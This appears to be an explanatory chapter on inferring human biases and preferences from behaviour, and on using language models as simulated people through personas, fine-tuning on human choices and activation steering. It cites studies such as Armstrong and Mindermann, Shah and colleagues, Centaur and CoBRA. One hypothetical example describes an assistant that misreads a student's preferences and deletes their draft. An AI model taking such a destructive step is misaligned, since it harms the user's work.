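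About half of the studies in Brown and colleagues' collection recruited participants at universities, who may not represent everyone else. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) ran three representative surveys of the US population, with real money at stake and 3,000 participants in total. Around half of the population was loss-tolerant, meaning willing to take a bet that loses money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that 70 to 90 percent of participants were loss-averse. Careless answers are unlikely to explain the difference, because people's attitudes to losses were fairly stable over time and matched their behaviour elsewhere. Loss-tolerant people were more likely to have gambled recently and kept more of their assets in stocks.

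In a population this mixed, the average may describe almost nobody. Suppose half of an app's users weigh losses 0.8 times as heavily as gains and the other half 3.2 times, for an average of 2. Each can take a bet with an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10. The bet appeals to anyone who weighs losses less than 1.5 times as heavily as gains, so half of the users accept, but a proxy that uses the average predicts that everyone will refuse.

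Most published estimates of myopia measure the extra factor that quasi-hyperbolic discounting applies to all future rewards, where 1 means no present bias. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and estimated the factor at 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). This difference can reverse a prediction. If the daily discount factor is close to 1, a person offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow values the $110 at about $103 and waits. If the same person is offered a treat worth 100 points today or one worth 110 points tomorrow, they value the later treat at about 82.5 points and take the one today.

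Physical therapy involves effort, for which present bias seems to lie between these two values. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, analysed 220 estimates from experiments in which participants divided money or work between an earlier and a later date. They put the factor for effort at about 0.88 to 0.91, or 0.90 to 0.93 after correcting for researchers' tendency to leave unexpected results unpublished. For money it was close to 1. In the money experiments, participants showed more present bias when researchers paid the "immediate" reward by the end of the session than when they paid it later the same day.

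The same person can also be more present-biased about one reward than another. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020), in *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, tested 697 low-income Chinese high school students with both money and food. The students showed strong present bias for both, but the two biases were only moderately correlated. Choices about money predicted the students' behaviour outside the experiment better than choices about food did. A designer therefore can't assume that the most realistic test will give the most useful estimate.

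Overconfidence has no comparable default, because it depends on the task. Someone may overestimate their chances in business while underestimating what an exercise programme can do for their shoulder. A designer modelling overconfidence needs data about the person and the task from the start.

### Two users who behave alike

Suppose the physical therapy app has two users, A and B. User A has a discount factor γ of 0.6 and correctly believes that a session has a 0.6 chance of helping. User B has a γ of 0.9 but believes the chance is only 0.3. Suppose also that both users' long-run aims justify a γ of 0.9, rather than the 0.6 used for the earlier two-day patient. User A is then myopic with accurate beliefs, and user B is far-sighted but underconfident.

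With Shin and colleagues' default settings for everything else, the condition from the previous section gives these values for exercising until recovery, compared with 0 for not exercising:

| Stages from recovery | Value to user A | Value to user B | What both users do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.58 | 5.41 | Exercise |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.24 | Exercise |
| 3 | −0.46 | −1.80 | Skip |

User B doubts the exercises but cares more about the distant reward, and the two differences cancel out. Both users also skip at every stage farther away, so their policies are identical. A designer could not tell them apart from a complete record of when they exercise, however long, which is called a failure of identifiability. The app still needs to distinguish them because they need different messages.

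Many other combinations of γ and belief lead to the same policy:

| Discount factor γ | Believed chances of progress that produce the same behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 to 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 to 0.39 |

Since the true chance is 0.6, a user who exercises only in the last two stages could be overconfident, accurate or underconfident. *Discovering User Types* (Ankile, Ham and colleagues, 2023) plots regions like these on "behaviour maps", with γ on one axis and confidence on the other. The maps are coloured by what the user does.

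The maps show that some tasks reveal more about a user's biases than others. When a user chooses between a small reward nearby and a larger one far away, Ankile and colleagues find that behaviour differs between low and high values of γ, but usually not between levels of confidence. Confidence matters more when a mistake could be disastrous, such as when a patient chooses between a gentle exercise programme and an intense one that might cause another injury. In their example of such a task, far-sighted users with different levels of confidence choose differently. A designer can draw these maps before collecting any data, then observe people in the tasks that best separate the biases they want to estimate.

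Inconsistent behaviour can help too, because the frequency of a choice carries more information than a yes or no. Suppose users A and B follow the noisy-rational model with β = 1, and only today's choice is noisy. When they are one stage from recovery, A exercises on 95 percent of days and B on 74 percent. But if B chooses more carefully, with β = 3, B's figure rises to 96 percent and the difference almost disappears. The designer could still tell them apart three stages from recovery, where A would exercise on 41 percent of days and B on 12 percent. However, estimating these percentages takes many days at the same stage, and a recovering patient moves from one stage to the next.

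### Observations that separate them

The simplest way to tell the two users apart is to ask each how likely a session is to help. If they report their beliefs accurately, user A will answer 60 percent and user B 30 percent.

The designer can also change the task. When a user is one stage from recovery, γ does not affect the decision, because the reward arrives on the same day as the last successful session. The user exercises if the believed chance of success times the value of recovery is greater than the effort. Suppose the app prescribes a harder session that takes 4 points of effort instead of 1. User A expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 points in return and does it, but User B expects only 3 and skips it.

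This test isolates the users' beliefs only if the designer knows what recovery is worth to them. A user with accurate beliefs who values recovery at 5 points would also expect a return of 3 and skip the session. Behaviour at this stage depends on the product of belief and value, so a designer who knows neither can't infer either one from behaviour alone.

To isolate γ, the designer can offer guaranteed rewards with different delays. Given a choice between 5 points now and 10 points in three days, user A values the later reward at 10 × 0.6³ = 2.16 and takes the 5 points. User B values it at 7.29 and waits. In practice the points would probably be money or vouchers, and the published estimates suggest that people discount these differently from exercise and health.

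Some changes to the task do not make the two users behave differently. If quitting the programme carries a penalty of 5 points, both users start exercising three stages from recovery instead of two, so their behaviour is still identical. With a penalty of 3 points, only user A starts earlier. A designer who tried only the larger penalty might wrongly conclude that A and B were the same kind of person.

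Economists have faced a similar problem with loss aversion. Someone's reaction to an outcome depends on both their loss aversion and their reference point. To find out whether expectations set the reference point, researchers changed what participants expected to earn and checked whether their behaviour changed, but the results were contradictory. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, point out that the researchers had assumed everyone was loss-averse. In theory, gain-seeking people, who weigh gains more heavily than losses, should react in the opposite direction. The two reactions can therefore cancel out in the average even if expectations do set the reference point.

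Campos-Mercade and colleagues therefore measured each person's attitude to losses first. In one experiment, 500 participants decided how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at 30 different rates of pay. Ten rates were fixed, such as 20 cents a row, and the rest were uncertain but had the same averages, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. Comparing answers at the fixed and uncertain rates let the researchers separate participants' attitudes to losses from their dislike of the work.

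The researchers then varied what participants could expect to earn. Each participant had a 50 percent chance of earning 20 cents a row and otherwise received a fixed sum, however much they worked. The fixed sum was most likely $20 in one condition and most likely nothing in the other. It gives participants no reason to transcribe more or fewer rows unless expectations affect the reference point. A second experiment tested the same theory on 1,024 people who could exchange one item for another.

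In both experiments, about three quarters of participants were loss-averse and a quarter were gain-seeking, and people with stronger loss aversion tended to react more strongly to the change in expectations. Gain-seeking participants reacted in the opposite direction in one experiment, as the theory predicts. In the other, they reacted in the same direction as loss-averse participants, but less strongly, which the theory can't explain. Even so, the researchers found much stronger evidence for expectations than they would have by assuming that everyone was loss-averse.

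### Why behaviour alone is not enough

These methods all rely on assumptions about how people choose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a designer cannot avoid such assumptions by collecting more data and preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, their name for a behavioural model. The planner turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The task is to infer the right pair (p, R) from the policy. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation can't help.

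Without further assumptions, every reward function fits the person's behaviour, because one can define a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using an earlier result, that acting on any guess is therefore risky. For every plan an assistant might follow, there is a possible reward function under which the plan's shortfall is at least half the worst shortfall any plan could have.

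A preference for simple explanations seems to be the obvious remedy, since a planner that ignores what a person wants looks contrived. But three absurd explanations turn out to be very simple. Applied to user A, who exercises only in the last two stages, they are:

| Explanation | What user A wants | How user A chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 point for each action A actually takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
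| Fully anti-rational | −1 point for each action A actually takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Wanting nothing | 0 points for everything | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the rewards |

All three explanations predict user A's behaviour perfectly, and none of them involves wanting a healthy shoulder. An app based on the fully rational explanation would leave user A alone, while one based on the anti-rational explanation would encourage A to skip sessions just when recovery was near.

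The proof measures the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the person's behaviour. Running the planner p on the reward function R gives the person's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three absurd pairs. Therefore:

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

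K is the length of the shortest program, and c is the length of the extra code. The true pair can't be simpler than the simplest pair that fits, so an absurd pair is at most slightly more complex than the true one.

A similar argument shows that choosing the simplest model doesn't even tell us whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it. Suppose we reverse the sign of every reward and add a line to the planner that reverses the signs back before it chooses. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. For user A, the new model describes someone who wants the shoulder to stay injured but whose bad planning leads them to heal it.

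The proof assumes a programming language in which the extra code is short. One could invent a language that expressed the true pair in a single character and made every other pair enormously long, but ordinary languages don't work like that. Measures of simplicity that also count running time don't solve the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner doesn't solve it either, since each absurd pair has one extremely simple part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs but still allow mixtures of them.

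Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. One of their reasons is that fully describing a person's biases takes a great deal of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another is that people disagree about what counts as rational, and can change their minds when the question is put differently. The practical conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture, because simplicity can't identify the true pair if the absurd ones are about equally simple.

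People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these, so a designer has to build them in. The example of users A and B already makes one such assumption, that a γ of 0.9 is right for both. If 0.6 were right for user A, A would behave in exactly the same way but have no bias.

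Asking people about their beliefs doesn't avoid the theorem either, because answering is also behaviour. The designer must still assume that user A understands the question and answers honestly. This is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality, and in this example it is enough to distinguish A from B.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who decides to call a bet. She may want to win the money, and judge from her cards that she will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two explanations give her opposite goals. If she were a computer program, someone who knew what the variables stood for could read the code to see which calculation she made. With a human player, someone would first have to work out which processes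 in her brain represent the cards and which represent her opponent's behaviour.

### Inferring wants and biases together

Allowing only a short list of biases is one way to make the problem manageable. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman do this in the work that introduced Alice and Beth, the two people choosing where to eat. In their model, a person can have false beliefs, discount hyperbolically (as a naive or a sophisticated planner) and choose with some noise. The model gives each combination of wants, beliefs and biases a starting probability, calculates how likely that combination is to produce the observed choices, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

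Suppose an observer sees Alice pass the turning to a nearby doughnut shop, walk on towards the vegetarian café, and stop for doughnuts at a second shop on the way. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Explanation | Probability before the walk | Chance of this walk if true | Probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice prefers doughnuts and knows both shops | 60% | 2% | 4.8% |
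| Alice prefers doughnuts but doesn't know the nearer shop | 20% | 60% | 47.6% |
| Alice prefers the café but gives in to temptation | 20% | 60% | 47.6% |

The walk nearly rules out the first explanation but doesn't distinguish ignorance from temptation. If the observer then learns that Alice has bought doughnuts at the nearer shop before, ignorance is ruled out and the probability of temptation rises to 91 percent. The observer reasonably concludes that Alice prefers the café, despite having watched her eat doughnuts.

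A model that allowed only for noise would lead to the opposite conclusion. It could explain the doughnuts only as Alice's real preference or a random slip, and each repetition would make a slip less plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Evans and colleagues' work as evidence that repeated mistakes mislead noisy-rational inference in this way.

Evans and colleagues also showed participants the choices they had given the model and asked what the person making them wanted. Like the model, the participants attributed the choices to systematic errors, and they appeared to allow for those errors when judging preferences. This is good evidence that the model's normative assumptions match people's. It can't show the inferred preferences are correct, because the people making the choices were fictional and had no real preferences to compare them with.

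Myopia is easier to identify in the restaurant task than in the physical therapy task. Ankile and colleagues, who recreated the restaurant task as a grid with two doughnut shops, a noodle shop and a vegan café, note that Evans and colleagues' model can produce behaviour that no combination of a constant γ and a confidence level can. An observer who sees such behaviour can reject the simpler model. The physical therapy task has only one goal and no temptations along the way, so a hyperbolic discounter has fewer chances to behave distinctively.

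The method still depends on having the right biases on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting but not for underestimating the work might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant that acted on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

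### Learning the behavioural model from data

The same study, by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), tests whether a computer can learn the behavioural model, so that the designer doesn't have to list the possible biases. The researchers assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough to work out what the person wants, because someone who wanted the opposite and planned to avoid getting it would act the same way and be just as consistent. So the researchers also assume either that the designer knows what the person wants in some tasks, or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

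Both versions use a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates the repeated calculations that solve the Bellman equation. If some of the person's wants are known, the network first learns how the person turns those wants into actions. The researchers then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function for each new task until the network's output matches what the person did. If none are known, the network first learns from simulated optimal agents. The researchers then adjust the network and the reward functions together to fit the person's behaviour.

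The researchers tested both versions on simulated people in random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. There were 12 kinds of simulated person: one optimal, two hyperbolic (naive and sophisticated), one myopic, one overconfident and one underconfident, plus a noisy version of each. Every test used 8,000 examples of behaviour. In the version with known wants, 7,000 of these came with the true rewards, and the network had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. To score a method, the researchers planned optimally for the reward function it inferred and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward this plan earned.

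| Method | Average over all 12 | Noisy, naive hyperbolic person | Overconfident person without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% | 52.8% | 87.5% |
| Assume the noisy-rational model | 79.7% | 77.3% | 70.7% |
| Learn, with wants known in some tasks | 89.5% | 98.5% | 82.1% |
| Learn, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 75.8% | 86.7% |
| Learn, with neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

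On average, learning worked better than either fixed assumption. Knowing some of the person's wants helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom neither fixed assumption did well. For the overconfident person without noise, assuming optimal behaviour worked slightly better than learning.

These comparisons used the neural network even for the fixed assumptions, and the network is an imperfect planner. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the score for an optimal person rose to 98.1 percent, compared with 86.9 and 88.5 percent for the two learning methods. The exact calculation also beat both learning methods for all five biased people without noise, although its assumption about them was wrong. It did badly with some noisy people, scoring 8.7 percent for one who was noisy but otherwise unbiased.

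In these grids, noise did more damage than bias, but this may not hold elsewhere. The researchers suggest that assuming optimality works well when a person reaches the best square, since the observer only has to see where they end up. Real people may never reach what they most want. User A, for example, won't start exercising if recovery is three stages away.

The amount of data is another obstacle, because the network learned from thousands of complete policies, far more data than a health app can collect from one user. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, designers need a middle ground between learning everything from data and fixing the biases in advance.

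The version with neither assumption shows how Armstrong and Mindermann's result can appear in practice. It scored 2.6 percent for every kind of person, which suggests that its inferred rewards had almost nothing to do with what the person wanted. Yet it predicted behaviour well. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards in place, it predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal person's actions, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner. A designer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the version with neither assumption, despite its 2.6 percent score.

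## Using a language model as the stand-in

The network that Shah and colleagues trained needed thousands of recorded policies to learn how a person plans. A language model needs less of this data because its developers have already trained it on an enormous amount of text by and about people. A designer can describe a situation in words, ask for a choice between A and B, and read off the probability the model assigns to each answer. These probabilities serve as a policy, so the designer can use the language model as a behavioural model without having to write one by hand.

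A drawback of using a language model is that it has no discount factor γ or loss-aversion coefficient to set. To make it choose like a myopic or loss-averse person, the designer can describe that person in the prompt, fine-tune the model on human choices, or change its activations while it runs.

### Describing the person in the prompt

The easiest method is a persona, a short description of the person the model should play. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025) tested whether personas change a model's biases in the expected way. It took a persona from earlier research, a helpful pharmacy shopkeeper called John Lin, and made a second version by changing his job to professor of economics. It then tested both for the framing effect, the tendency to react differently to the same facts depending on whether they are worded positively or negatively.

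Earlier work suggests that economists are less prone to this effect, so the professor should have shown less of it than the shopkeeper. A model with no persona should have behaved more like the shopkeeper, since few people are economists. Of four models, only GPT-4o Mini matched both predictions. In DeepSeek-v3 the professor was more susceptible than the shopkeeper, and in Mistral 7B the persona made little difference.

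A designer can also name the bias in the prompt. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested several prompts against the choices of 1,648 people. The study used six classic decision problems, which participants faced in a chat with a bot after either an easy conversation or one that taxed their memory. People showed a statistically clear bias in six of the 12 combinations of problem and conversation.

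When told only that it was a participant in a study, GPT-4.1 showed a bias in the six cases where people did and in three where they did not, so it matched people in 9 of 12 cases. When told to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, it matched people in only 7, because it showed a bias in five cases where they did not.

Even when the model shared a bias with people, the size of the bias could be very different from its size in people. One problem offered a choice between two university jobs and varied which one the person already held. After the easy conversation, the effect on people was equivalent to a shift from 39 to 61 percent in the share choosing a job. The effect on GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt was equivalent to a shift from 1 to 99 percent, so a workforce simulated this way would contain almost nobody willing to change jobs.

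Telling the model to be biased did help with a problem about public transport. On that problem, the taxing conversation strengthened the framing effect in people, and only the prompt that named biases reproduced this change. No single prompt was best at everything, and Pilli and Nallur could tell which prompt suited which purpose only because they had human answers to compare with the model's.

### Training on human choices

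Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, here records of what people chose. For *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected 160 psychology experiments with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. They rewrote every experiment as plain text so that one model could learn from gambles, memory tests and planning tasks. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. During training they counted only errors in predicting the participants' responses, so the model was not trained to repeat the instructions.

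To predict a choice, Centaur reads the instructions and everything the participant has done so far in the experiment. Binz and colleagues scored it by the probability it gave to the choice the participant made. They reported the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, which the table converts back into a percentage, the geometric mean of the probabilities.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised cognitive model |
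|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar planning task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar kind of task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared. These models, which include prospect theory and learning models, were each designed for one kind of experiment. Centaur's advantage was largest when the researchers added a third option. In that case, the specialised model did little better than guessing.

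Binz and colleagues also had Centaur complete whole experiments by itself, using its own earlier choices as the history for each new one. In one planning task, its strategies varied across runs in much the same way as the participants' did. A designer modelling a mixed population needs this variation, which a weaker model might miss by playing like the average participant every time.

Centaur's data did not link the same participant across experiments, so it could not learn how a person's impatience in one task relates to their caution in another. Such links would help a health app if, for example, a short test with money could predict how a patient will approach exercise. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected the missing data for *Cross-Centaur*. The public version of their dataset has 261,551 decisions by 591 people. Each participant did tasks from two of four families: learning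 which option pays best, weighing risk or delay, finding patterns, and dealing with other people.

Asano and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the one behind Centaur, first on Centaur's data and then on their own. In the second stage, the model was given a person's choices in one task and learned to predict the same person's choices in another. To check that it was using information about the individual, they sometimes swapped in a different person's choices. On tasks about risk and delay, the right person's record helped a little. The model gave people's actual choices an average probability of 45 percent with that record, 42 percent with someone else's and 41 percent with none.

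The improvement also depended on including the tested task in training. When the researchers withheld the task with gambles, the second stage of training reduced the average probability from 60 to 59 percent. When they withheld the task with earlier and later rewards, the average stayed at about 75 percent. These two tasks are the closest in the dataset to economists' tests of risk attitudes and myopia. In a learning task, the model's predictions also varied less from person to person than the participants' behavior did.

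### Steering the activations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it produces the next word. Steering adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations:

h′ = h + m × v

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the steering vector and m sets how strongly the vector acts. Changing m is as easy as changing γ in a hand-written proxy, if the designer can find a vector for the right tendency.

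Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, found a vector for risk-taking in Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. They offered the model two gambles with different chances of winning $0, $50 or $100. They kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random one, and repeated this 3,000 times. If the model follows the noisy-rational rule, the share of rounds in which it holds a gamble is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the gamble's value to the model. The shares can therefore be used to estimate how much the model values each gamble. For example, if it holds one gamble twice as often as another, it would choose the first over the second two times out of three.

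The researchers then asked the model how attractive each gamble was, recorded its activations, and used regression to find the combination of activations that best predicted the map. They used the regression weights as the steering vector. Adding this vector made the model take more risks, and subtracting it made the model take fewer. A vector made by contrasting words about risk with words about safety had little effect on the same choices, which suggests that a model can represent risk as a topic without using that representation to make choices.

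A single vector for risk-taking would not make the model choose as people typically do. People tend to prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but to gamble when the same sums are losses. A vector that pushes the model towards risk in both cases would make its choices more like people's for losses and less like people's for gains.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared steering and prompting as ways to induce emotions that affect people's attitudes to risk. Qwen3-4B refused nearly every gamble, however good, when the prompt told it to be afraid. Steering it towards fear had a smaller and less reliable effect, but the model still accepted more gambles as the odds improved, which is closer to how people behave.

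The steered model also accepted a possible loss only when the possible gain exceeded it by a roughly fixed amount, whereas in ordinary loss aversion the required extra gain grows with the loss. If that fixed amount were $10, the model would risk losing $10 only for a possible gain of at least $20, the same as a person with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2. But it would risk losing $100 for a possible gain of $110, while the person would require $200. A designer who tested only bets of about $10 would think the two were the same.

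### Adjusting a model until it shows the right amount of bias

After their experiment with personas, Liu, Shang and Jin built CoBRA, a system that repeatedly measures a model's bias and adjusts the model until the measured bias reaches a target. CoBRA measures bias with tests taken from classic experiments, including the Asian disease problem.

In the original problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. One group of participants chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another group chooses between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Both groups have the same options, but people tend to prefer the certain outcome when the options are described in terms of lives saved, and the gamble when they are described in terms of deaths.

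CoBRA's sample version leaves out the gamble. It describes one programme that will save 200 of the 600 people and another that will result in 400 deaths, which is the same outcome in different words. The model says which it prefers on a five-point scale. Suppose a designer wants an agent with a framing effect of 2.6 on CoBRA's scale from 0 to 4. The process would go like this:

1. CoBRA presents many versions of the problem, with the answers in random order, and records the probability of each answer.
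2. It multiplies each probability by the points for that answer, adds up the results, and averages the totals over all versions. This gives the bias index.
3. If the index is below 2.6, CoBRA strengthens the bias, and if the index is above 2.6, it weakens the bias.
4. It measures again and repeats the adjustment until the index is close to 2.6.

With invented probabilities, the first and last measurements might look like this:

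| Answer | Points | Probability at first | Probability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers "200 saved" | 4 | 10% | 25% |
| Somewhat prefers "200 saved" | 3 | 20% | 30% |
| No preference | 2 | 40% | 30% |
| Somewhat prefers "400 die" | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Strongly prefers "400 die" | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| **Bias index** | | **2.0** | **2.6** |

CoBRA can adjust the bias in three ways. It can instruct the model in the prompt to show the bias at a level between 0 and 100 percent. It can add a steering vector to the model's activations, which it finds by comparing activations under prompts with an instruction to show the bias, an instruction to avoid it, or neither. Or it can fine-tune one copy of the model on biased answers and another on unbiased ones, then add a multiple of the difference between their weights to the original model's weights. Prompting gave the widest range of bias,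 but small changes in the stated level sometimes caused large jumps, while steering changed the bias more smoothly. Designers who can only access a model through a company's interface have to use the prompt.

An unbiased agent should have no preference between two descriptions of the same outcome, so it should score 2 on the index. A score of 0 means a strong bias in the opposite direction. Because the sample version contains no gamble, we can't tell from a score of 2.6 whether an agent takes more risks when the wording mentions deaths, the behaviour that made the original experiment famous.

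To test whether the adjustments carry over to new situations, Liu, Shang and Jin tuned agents on insurance questions and then gave them the Asian disease problem. Settings that produced a stronger bias in one test almost always did so in the other, with a rank correlation above 0.96. The two situations differ only modestly, because both tests use differently worded descriptions.

A demonstration with free writing is more convincing. The researchers tuned five agents to different strengths of the bandwagon effect, the tendency to do what others do, and showed them up to 15 gloomy social media posts. Agents with a stronger bandwagon effect then wrote gloomier posts. When the researchers instead used prompts to give agents no, little, some or much of the effect, there was no stable order in how gloomy the agents' posts were.

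CoBRA comes with tests for four biases, which do not include loss aversion, overconfidence or myopia. A designer could add a test for loss aversion, such as a series of bets with an even chance of winning or losing, and adjust the model until its loss-aversion coefficient was close to 2. The target still has to come from data on people, because the loop can only make the model match the number the designer enters.

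### How unaltered models choose

How much adjustment a model needs depends on how it chooses before it is adjusted. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 9,831 choices between gambles, each of which at least 15 people had faced in an earlier study. They asked the models to predict what a person would choose, either by answering immediately or by reasoning step by step first.

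When GPT-4o used step-by-step reasoning to predict people's choices between gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected-value maximisation, the rule of always choosing the gamble that pays most on average. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with this rule. The results were similar when models made the choices themselves. GPT-4o's predictions of monkeys' choices were closer to people's real choices than its predictions of people's choices were.

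Models that answered immediately were less rational but not much more like people. GPT-4-Turbo's answers sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation between its predictions and people's choices slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, but raised the mean squared error from 0.14 to 0.16. The error probably rose partly because the model tended to predict that everyone would choose the same gamble when it reasoned this way. If 60 percent of people choose gamble A, a prediction that everyone will choose it correctly identifies the more popular gamble but is 40 percentage points too high.

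This mistake is easy to miss because people also assume that others are rational. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues described someone choosing one of several sets of objects and asked the models what that person preferred. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those people had made from the same choices, and both were close to the inferences of a formula that assumes rational choice. Someone who reads simulated choices to check whether they look realistic will therefore tend to approve of ones that are too rational, and would find the error only by comparing them with real choices.

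People don't always make this assumption. Evans and colleagues' participants allowed for temptation and ignorance, but they read about choices that showed signs of a mistake, which a single sensible-looking choice does not.

The models in this study are now old, and later work gives a more complicated picture. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked four families of models classic questions from psychology, comparing older with newer versions and smaller with larger ones. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay. For example, people who have just received $1,000 usually prefer a sure $500 more to an even chance of $1,000 more, but people who have received $2,000 usually prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $500. The final sums are the same either way, so the switch is irrational. Ten other questions, including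 tests of overconfidence, were about beliefs and had correct answers.

On preference questions, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus gave the same answer as most people to four of the six questions, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. On belief questions, larger and newer models were more often correct, which made them less human-like. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. A designer who used one of these larger models unmodified could get a simulated person with human-like attitudes to losses but almost no overconfidence.

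Bini and colleagues (January 2026) began their work in 2023, so they did not include models trained specifically to reason. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik included such models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026). They gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles and varied the order of the options, the wording, and whether the question asked for an explanation.

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose almost as an expected-value maximiser would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5 with that rule, but they did not choose much like people either. Among the leading models, the highest correlation with people's choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Conversational models often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the options or reworded gains as losses,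 which affected people much less. Many of these models' irrational choices therefore came from irrelevant details of the prompt, and such errors can't stand in for a human bias.

Tak and colleagues also found that when models reasoned before answering, they moved towards expected-value maximisation and showed little loss aversion. The models also reversed the endowment effect seen in the mug experiments, where owners asked for more than buyers would pay.

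### Why the studies seem to disagree

Bini and colleagues found that models' preferences became more human-like as the models improved, while the other studies found that models were too rational. The studies disagree mostly because they measured different things. Claude 3 Opus, for example, gave the majority's answer to most of Bini and colleagues' preference questions. Yet in Liu and colleagues' study, its step-by-step predictions correlated at 0.76 with expected-value maximisation, far above the 0.48 for people.

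Both results can be true of the same model. Bini and colleagues used six well-known questions that psychologists designed to make people choose irrationally, and counted how often the model agreed with the majority. Liu and colleagues used thousands of gambles that few people have discussed, and compared the model's answers with the proportion of people who chose each option. A model could have learned the usual answers to the famous questions from its training text and still choose rationally on other questions. Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles partly to avoid this problem.

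Bini and colleagues compared models by size and age, while Ge and colleagues found that training in mathematical reasoning mattered most. Among the open models in Ge and colleagues' study, larger ones tended to be both more human-like and closer to expected-value maximisation. Size can therefore have the effect that Bini and colleagues reported even though reasoning has the opposite effect.

The evidence on newer models conflicts. The trend Bini and colleagues found suggests that their preferences will be more human-like, but many newer models reason before they answer, which makes them more rational. The evidence on reasoning is probably the better guide, because it comes from newer models and compares the same model with and without reasoning. Whether the model reasons first is therefore one of the settings that determine how biased a human proxy will be.

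### The same choices for different reasons

Even if a designer finds or tunes a model that makes the same choices as people in every test so far, the model may choose for different reasons. Its choices can then diverge from people's when the situation changes. Users A and B of the physical therapy app, for example, behaved identically for different reasons until the app prescribed a harder session.

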